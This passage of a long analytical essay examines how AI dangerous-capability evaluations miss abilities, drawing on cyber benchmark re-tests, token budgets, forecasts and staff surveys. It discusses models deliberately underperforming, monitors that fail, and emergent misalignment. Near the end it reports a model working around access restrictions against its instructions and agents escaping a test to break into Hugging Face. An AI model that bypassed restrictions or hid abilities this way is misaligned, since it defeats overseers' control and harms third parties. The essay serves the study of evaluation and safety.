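| Meta's prompt, repeated by Google, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection, 1 attempt | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
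| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with better crash detection for memory corruption) | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt reached a score of 0.20, while one attempt with Naptime reached 0.71. Wording also mattered for a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

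The memory corruption results are more mixed. Better crash detection doubled the single-attempt score without giving the model any help, so the original scoring had apparently missed about half of its successes. Naptime then raised the score only a little on one attempt but a lot over twenty. Glazunov and Brand also found that some programs had an easy, unintended way to crash. Removing it cut their best score from 0.76 to 0.55, so the original tests were too lenient in this respect, though too strict in others.

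Bhatt and colleagues seem to have erred in interpreting their results, when they treated a low score under one restrictive set-up as evidence about real attacks. There is little sign that they designed Meta's set-up believing GPT-4 Turbo was weak. They expected exploitation skills to grow with coding ability, and they needed answers in a fixed format so that software could read them.

Their conclusion may still have been right. Even after the perfect score, Glazunov and Brand thought these tools needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's team had said in advance that reliable success would indicate a breakthrough. Google's team got that success on one type of test and called the research "rather basic". A threshold that evaluators set while scores are low may mean much less than they thought.

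Both companies continued the work. Wan, Nikolaidis and Song (2024) announced Meta's next version that July, with new tests of autonomous cyber operations. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* describes how Naptime's successor, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code was released. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt.

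### A high-school hacking test and two contests

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, re-tested models on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to find a hidden string called a flag. The team solved 95% of the puzzles it attempted and compared this with the 29% that Google DeepMind had reported.

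That comparison mixes different models, since Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0 and Palisade mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The results for GPT-4o alone are more informative. In a set-up close to the benchmark's original, GPT-4o solved 30% of 85 puzzles with one attempt and 50% with ten. With five attempts, more turns, better tools, and prompts that made it plan and reason before each action, it solved 92%.

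In the basic set-up, with one attempt each, the older GPT-4 solved 47% of the puzzles and GPT-4o solved 30%. An evaluator who ran only that test could have concluded that the newer model was worse at hacking and needed less scrutiny.

Some of the gain may not reflect hacking ability. The agents sometimes submitted flags from unrelated puzzles, which suggests that parts of the benchmark were in their training data. When Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine puzzles right, seven of them in one or two turns. Memory alone can't easily explain the same model's rise from 30% to 92%, although extra attempts give it more chances to recall an answer. The researchers also improved their agent after studying its failures on these puzzles, so some improvements might not carry over to new puzzles.

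Palisade then invited anyone to look for better set-ups. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two hacking contests in March 2025 in which AI agents competed alongside people. For the first, they chose 20 puzzles that they expected AI to solve about half the time, based on trials with their own earlier agent. Four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 of the 20.

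The organisers' forecast was wrong for two reasons. The earlier agent solved 14 puzzles instead of the expected 10. If its real success rate were 50%, it would solve at least that many by luck about 6% of the time. The rest of the gap came from agents with other designs. One contestant spent 17 hours on an agent and another team spent about 500, and both agents solved 19 puzzles. But contestants could choose their own models, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from better elicitation and how much from better models.

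In the second contest, a week later, Palisade's best agent solved 5 of 62 puzzles, after solving 19 of 20 in the first. Palisade had spent months warning about weak elicitation, but it had not built its set-up for agents to interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the new puzzles required. An outside team's agent solved 20. If Palisade had been the only entrant, the best AI score would have been 5.

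Contest results also depend on who enters. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, though one they hadn't invited joined. Only two AI teams entered the second contest.

### Larger token budgets

More recent re-tests often change only how long a model may work, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million also improved results on public software engineering benchmarks by about 25%.

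In another study, AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Increasing the number of tokens from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. Newer models also did better with the same number of tokens. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

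According to AISI, the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose Heron solves 10% of break-in tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 6 percentage points with each doubling. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so Heron would solve about 30% with 10 million tokens and about 50% with 100 million. Evaluators who set their danger threshold at 40% and stopped at 10 million tokens would clear Heron, though a criminal could cross the threshold by using more tokens. AISI cautions that its samples are large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

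Evaluators can easily rely on outdated beliefs when they choose a budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that newer models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. Suppose Heron's predecessor stopped improving after 2 million tokens. A cap of 2 million would have been sensible for that model, but if the team kept it for Heron, the test would miss more of Heron's ability.

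AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps a test running where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. This should reduce wasted computing, but evaluators still have to judge whether the token budget is large enough, because a model that fails every attempt by running out of tokens also produces a stable result.

### Why first teams stop short

Evaluators can miss some of a model's ability for many reasons other than a belief that the model is weak. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests even though it says the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to compare them. Turtayev and colleagues criticised earlier teams for weak elicitation, but left OpenAI's o1-preview out of their own multiple-attempt tests because testing it that way would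 have taken too much computing.

The second team may also have methods that didn't exist when the first team worked. Newer methods explain only part of Palisade's result. Google DeepMind published its 29% score in March 2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, which Palisade's best agent used for planning. But removing o1-preview reduced the score only from 95% to 92%, and researchers had published the main prompting technique by 2023. Google DeepMind could have tried that technique, though how much it would have helped Gemini 1.0 is unknown.

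Re-tests are a biased sample as well. People are more likely to repeat a test if they suspect that the first team missed something, and a large gap makes a better paper than a small one. We therefore can't tell from the published gaps how much a typical evaluation misses. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap has stayed stable or shrunk since GPT-4, because companies now train models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), which brings out much of their ability. The commenter says this applies mainly to tasks like those in training and to similar token budgets, so AISI's results with larger budgets are compatible with the guess.

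None of these re-tests had a second team with the same time and money as the first but different expectations, so researchers can't separate the effect of beliefs from these other causes.

### From low scores to rule-out claims

For a while, AI companies used low test scores to justify releasing their models. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR explains their implicit reasoning that a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. This argument became harder to make as scores rose. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the LAB-Bench questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to the human experts' score of 79%.

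The companies' reports from 2025 contain several signs of weak elicitation. Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported 0.21 for version 3.6 and 0.24 for version 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from version 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for version 3.6 was about ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two versions. Anthropic fairly cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but readers still couldn't tell how much ability its set-up had missed.

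The number of attempts made a similar difference. OpenAI and Anthropic gave models one attempt at AI research tasks, although a user can often try several times and keep the best result. Google DeepMind also allowed one attempt at first and reported a score of about 0.15. When it later recalculated the score allowing several attempts, it got about 0.72.

Some rule-out claims were also hard to check because the companies didn't say what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI argued that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they did not do well enough on professional-level hacking puzzles. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of those puzzles without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been too high. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that models did too well on its version of LAB-Bench for the test to rule anything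 out. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic said the models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier judgement.

The companies may have had good reasons they did not publish, and a model can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor, as GPT-4 Turbo probably was in 2024. But evaluators can easily move a threshold they never state. A team confident in its model can read 70% as falling short of the threshold, while a worried team can read it as a warning.

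Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose stricter rules for studies that compare people working with and without AI. They define uplift as

U = (performance with AI)/(performance without AI).

Evaluators would choose in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, such as U = 5, and recruit enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. If they found no significant difference, they would also have to show that the data ruled out an uplift of that size. Companies can now run a small study, find nothing significant and treat the result as reassuring. Better statistics would prevent that, but they wouldn't show what participants would have achieved with a better tool or a larger token budget, so Vaccaro and colleagues also want studies to vary the tool and the budget.

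### When elicitation can limit the risk

Because tests give only a lower limit on a model's ability, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that safeguards must go beyond what tests demonstrate, by an unknown margin. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, examines when evaluators could justify an upper limit in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* Like Barnett and Thiergart, it treats human misuse separately from models acting on their own.

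For human misuse, it agrees that a red team with more people and skill than the likely attackers, such as 100 full-time specialists against lone amateurs, should bring out at least as much of the model's ability as those attackers could. This holds only while the model and its surroundings stay the same. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, the red team can't stand in for every researcher who might improve it later. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the test as methods improve.

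For models acting by themselves, evaluators need to show that the model would have performed as well as it could in the test. They could prompt a version trained to help with any request, list everything that could make it underperform, such as reluctance to cause harm, and argue that its training removed these causes. They could also train the model directly on the dangerous skill, then test it on separate tasks. If underperformance is penalized during training, the model should become less likely to underperform.

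The second method often relies on human demonstrations, which assumes that people know a good way to do the task. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy an expert could teach it a strategy that suits it less well than its own. Suppose human specialists show Heron how to break into a network with a few careful moves, while Heron would do best by testing hundreds of quick guesses. Heron might learn to imitate the specialists perfectly and still score lower than it would have without the training. The evaluators would then take that score as Heron's limit, although it mostly measured how well Heron copied people.

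Reinforcement learning can find strategies that no person would suggest, because it rewards whatever works. But the model has to try a strategy before training can reward it, and there may be too many possibilities to search. A model could also avoid promising strategies on purpose. Redwood Research thinks developers could often deal with this by telling the model which strategy to try, but that requires people to think of the strategy first.

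Redwood Research considers the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". One way to study it is to train a model to hide a known ability and then check whether the usual elicitation recovers it. Recovery would be good evidence that the same elicitation works against similar kinds of hiding. It would be weak evidence about abilities that nobody has yet managed to bring out, because experimenters need to know about an ability before they can train a model to hide it.

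### Skipping the easy questions

Evaluators can also expect too much of a model and skip tests that seem too easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

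The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on four tries at each of the four variants, the average fell to 86%. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all correct is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from n. The score for a group is the product of these chances for its four questions. One wrong answer in a group's 24 tries therefore reduces the group's score from 100% to 33%.

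Requiring all 16 tries to be right is a harsh measure, but the 86% is higher than it would be if mistakes were scattered at random. A model with a 97% chance of getting any question right on each try would get all 16 tries right on only about 61% of questions. The best models instead fail repeatedly on the same few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, got 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when it needed only one success in four, so extra attempts hardly helped.

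Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail while they were building the test, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. People answered only 91% of the final set's original questions correctly, and they had one try at each, so there is no human equivalent of the 86%. The study did not examine why evaluators leave out easy questions. They might prefer hard questions because these are better for ranking the best models.

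Even so, the results are a reason not to choose tests by how hard they feel to people. Kelly and colleagues drew their final set from a larger pool of questions. Across 19 types of question in that pool, the types that people found easier tended to be harder for models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Visual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

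Whether a weakness like this matters depends on the model's job. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so tests of dangerous abilities should count the best of many attempts. But a monitor has to be right every time. Suppose Heron's developer uses an AI monitor to read screenshots of Heron's work, but doesn't test whether it can read overlapping windows because the task seems trivial. The monitor could miss the same warning every time it appears, and a second monitor from another company might miss it too. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few mistakes.

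## Predictions and surveys compared with what models turned out to do

Repeated tests rarely show what the first team believed, but published forecasts include a number and a date that anyone can check later. However, forecasters seldom design the tests. A virologist who wrongly predicts a model's score hasn't necessarily missed a danger, and an evaluator with the same wrong belief might still have run the right test.

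### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021, professional forecasters working for the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted how well AI would do on MATH, a set of high-school math competition problems. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

A larger exercise followed in 2022, when 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given a 21.4% probability to the score AI later achieved on the MATH benchmark, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%. The experts gave an 8.6% probability to AI reaching gold-medal performance at the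 International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Across four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%.

Events with a 9% probability happen about one time in eleven, so a 9% forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. But AI beat expectations on all four questions. One unexpected advance in language models could have raised every score, so the four questions aren't independent tests. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That comparison covered 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving topics like energy prices, so it doesn't prove that trend lines are the best guide to AI.

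The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The question closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most predicted this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

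Every month, the same institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's experts expected AI to solve 14% of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by 2030. AI reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

A more recent survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours succeeds four times out of five on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest known horizon when it opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure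 of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Forecasters did better in a survey run by the publication AI Digest and analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its monthly newsletter and X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table includes some of their forecasts alongside the others.

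| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
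| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking puzzles), end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because of when people answered. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that some answered before OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% in late 2024, which was already above their median forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered later made much higher forecasts.

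The largest benchmark error in this survey was on hacking, the one skill of the five that evaluators would treat as dangerous. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on the few dozen explanations respondents gave. Some respondents relied on how hard the puzzles seemed instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The second group was predicting what companies would publish, so their low forecasts don't necessarily mean they thought the models were weak.

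Some people have overestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast progress, with what had happened. The group first estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, then raised this to about 75% in July 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that AI company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most.

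Todd, a member of the expert panel, also scored personal forecasts. One was that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the score was 94%, though not on quite the same test, because a June revision had fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

Todd gives two reasons for guessing too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also thought in percentage points when scores were growing by multiples. Suppose Heron's predecessor solved 2% of break-in tasks and Heron solves 4%. Someone who adds two points each time expects the next three models to solve 6%, 8% and 10%, but if the score doubles each time, they will solve 8%, 16% and 32%. The error is small for the next model but large two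 releases later, and that later model may be the one the evaluator is building tests for.

### A mathematical problem that almost nobody expected AI to solve

The biggest forecasting error on record concerns unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, with a computer-checked proof, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof shows that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize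 Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day.

Other forecasts were less far off. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. The result is compatible with that answer, but the answer would have been little help in planning the next year's tests. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In June 2026, the median prediction of the 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. Their question was stricter, since it required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

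OpenAI's staff were surprised too. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the model had been in training only since late August. On 1 September, after rumours that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set the model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The effort grew from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, ran for about 88 hours and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

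In this rare case, the people with the wrong belief also ran the test, and they still found the ability. But they seem to have tried because of a rumour and the prestige of the problem. A safety team that expects a model to fail would have trouble getting 10,000 agents and millions of dollars to check. If OpenAI had stopped at 100 agents, it might have recorded a null result that matched everyone's expectations.

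### Help for novices in the laboratory

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people do biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial that CSIS used in its comparison of proxies. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, with the companies' biological safety filters turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

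Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they were known. The medians below come from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
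| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst. The virologists overestimated the novices by the most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their median estimates also imply the smallest benefit from AI, which is the quantity that matters for AI policy. There were only 17 virologists, so neither comparison is firm.

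The trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted ratios. Only four people in the AI group completed all three tasks. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The ratio is far less certain, because only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect it.

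Hong and colleagues found some signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of them successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it (P = 0.059). The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the trial makes a fivefold benefit unlikely, and that was the size Vaccaro and colleagues used as their example of an uplift worth worrying about.

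The participants' beliefs also changed between the second week and the eighth. People without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it was helping less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Most forecasters have only read about a model's test scores, which puts them in a similar position to the group without AI.

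Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. An evaluator who shared both beliefs would have scheduled the written test too late and then treated a high score as stronger evidence of practical help than it was. The models in the lab trial are more than a year old, so its result is a poor basis for ruling out help from current ones.

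Forecasters may have relied on the trial's result more than it warranted. After learning it, they predicted a median success rate of 7% for the AI group if the trial were repeated in 2026, and half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. But four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 13%, and newer models would add to that uncertainty. Parry and colleagues describe the narrower spread of opinion as a growing consensus, though it could also mean that forecasters had anchored on a single number.

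Two sets of forecasts suggest that people may not raise their estimate of a danger when a model passes the test they had said would worry them. In the earlier biology study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI had already matched it when the 77 forecasters answered a similar question, but their median was again 0.3%. They were a different group, and their definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the results don't prove that forecasters were inconsistent.

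### Guessing untested abilities from observed ones

Evaluators have to guess what a model can do from the few things they have seen it do. To study how people make such guesses, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), showed people a question that someone had answered correctly or incorrectly, then asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, so a language-processing program could partly predict their guesses.

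The researchers then compared the guesses with how the models performed. When mistakes were heavily penalized, more capable models, such as GPT-4, sometimes did worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9 points. The model is then worth using only on questions it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. A weak model makes obvious mistakes, so people trust it with very little. A strong model answers hard questions well, so people expect it to get easier-looking ones right too, but it gets some of those wrong.

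This kind of inference usually works with people, because someone who can do calculus can nearly always count. Kelly and colleagues' results show why it fails with AI, since models often gave wrong answers to picture questions that people found easy. The same inference could mislead Heron's evaluators in the other direction. If they see Heron fail at a simple file search, they may conclude that it couldn't manage a break-in, though the two skills may be largely unrelated.

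The people in this study were not evaluators, and the models are now old. Professionals who work with AI every day have probably learned some of its peculiarities. The study also measured which questions people would give a model and did not ask them to write a test plan. It still offers a plausible reason why a belief about a model's capabilities can be wrong even when every observation behind it is accurate.

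### Predicting what a model will do

Recorded predictions about propensities are harder to find than predictions about scores. One example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. They expected the model to write insecure code. It also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned.

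Before publication, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and admiration for Hitler. This method helps guard against hindsight bias, because people who read a finished paper often feel that they could have predicted it. But a surprise rating is less informative than a probability, because it doesn't show whether the researchers thought the result had a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. Someone might also rate a result as surprising mainly because it is lurid.

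Their surprise matters for coverage because even a sensible test plan would probably have missed the behavior. Suppose a customer takes a batch of its own code, some of it insecure, and trains Heron further on it. The evaluators would naturally check whether Heron now writes worse code, but few would think to ask for its views on humanity. This survey suggests that consulting other experts would not have added that question to the plan either.

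### When the evaluators' belief is the result

All these comparisons need an outcome that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and some don't have one. For example, the 421 respondents in AI Digest's survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it to high, and Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much models could help non-experts.

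A company's rating is a judgement by its staff, so the forecasters may have misjudged the companies' caution as well as the models' abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. A company can reach that conclusion by learning that its model is dangerous or by losing confidence in its tests. OpenAI's rating doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, since the model Epoch AI points to, GPT-5.2, is later than any the novices used.

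Beliefs matter even more when companies decide whether a model could automate AI research. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, did so well on most of the company's automated tests of this ability that the tests could no longer rule it out. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

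That "none" came partly from follow-up questions. Some of the 16 first gave answers suggesting that the model could reach the threshold. Anthropic went back to them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Checking odd answers is reasonable, and some of these people had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. But if a company questions only the people who give alarming answers, it will miss anyone who wrongly answered "no", so the follow-up can only make the result more reassuring.

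Staff who use a model all day know things about it that no benchmark captures, and a survey may well be the best evidence available once the tests are too easy for the model. But the 16 respondents share an employer, tools and habits of working with the model, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. They also had to judge what the model could do with tools that didn't exist yet.

People can misjudge how much AI is already helping them. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of current models. AI Futures Project likewise lowered its estimate of how much AI had been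 speeding up AI research in early 2025.

Errors in staff surveys lead to lost coverage more directly than errors in forecasts do. If the virologists mispredict the result of a trial, the trial still takes place and reveals the mistake. Anthropic had no other test that could reliably have revealed a mistake by the 16 staff it surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6.

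## Case reports from OpenAI: the long-running model and the Hugging Face intrusion

An incident postmortem explains how a failure happened and why nobody prevented it or caught it sooner. It can link a particular belief to a particular missed danger, which forecasts and surveys rarely do. OpenAI published postmortems of two cases in the summer of 2026. In one, an internal model kept looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In the other, AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

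### How to read a postmortem

People who write postmortems already know the outcome, and in 1975 Baruch Fischhoff tested how such knowledge affects judgement. He had people read a passage about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them which of four outcomes had happened, varying the outcome he gave, and then asked everyone to estimate how likely each had been. People gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told, and they judged the facts that pointed to it more relevant. In a second experiment, the effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, persisted even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

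Suppose a security team looks into 200 unusual alerts from hacking tests in three months, and one of them precedes a break-in. The postmortem will describe that alert in detail and leave out the other 199, so the decision to dismiss it will look worse than it did at the time. It may still have been a bad decision, but readers can't judge that without knowing how alarming the other alerts looked.

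Postmortems also cover only failures. If evaluators relied on outdated beliefs during half of all tests, those beliefs would appear in about half of all postmortems even if they did no harm. To show that such beliefs cause failures, researchers would need to compare these cases with tests that went well, which companies seldom write about publicly.

The organisation responsible for an incident often writes the report on it, which can affect the wording. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face case and a shorter summary. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could", which comes much closer to admitting fault.

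The strongest evidence in a postmortem therefore dates from before people knew the outcome, such as the time of an alert or a decision to let a test continue. An organisation's later explanation of that decision is weaker evidence.

### A model that kept trying

The earlier postmortem, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), concerns a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to it, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

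In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest in training small language models and told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the idea and used it.

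The restrictions had probably looked stronger than they were because no earlier model had tested them so hard. Suppose Heron's predecessor tried to leave its test environment in 1% of runs and succeeded in 30% of those attempts. There would be a 55% chance of seeing no escapes in 200 runs, and the evaluators might attribute that to the environment's security. If Heron tries in every run, it will escape in 30% of them, even if it is no better at hacking than its predecessor. A belief about a safeguard can therefore become wrong when a model's tendencies change, even if its capabilities don't.

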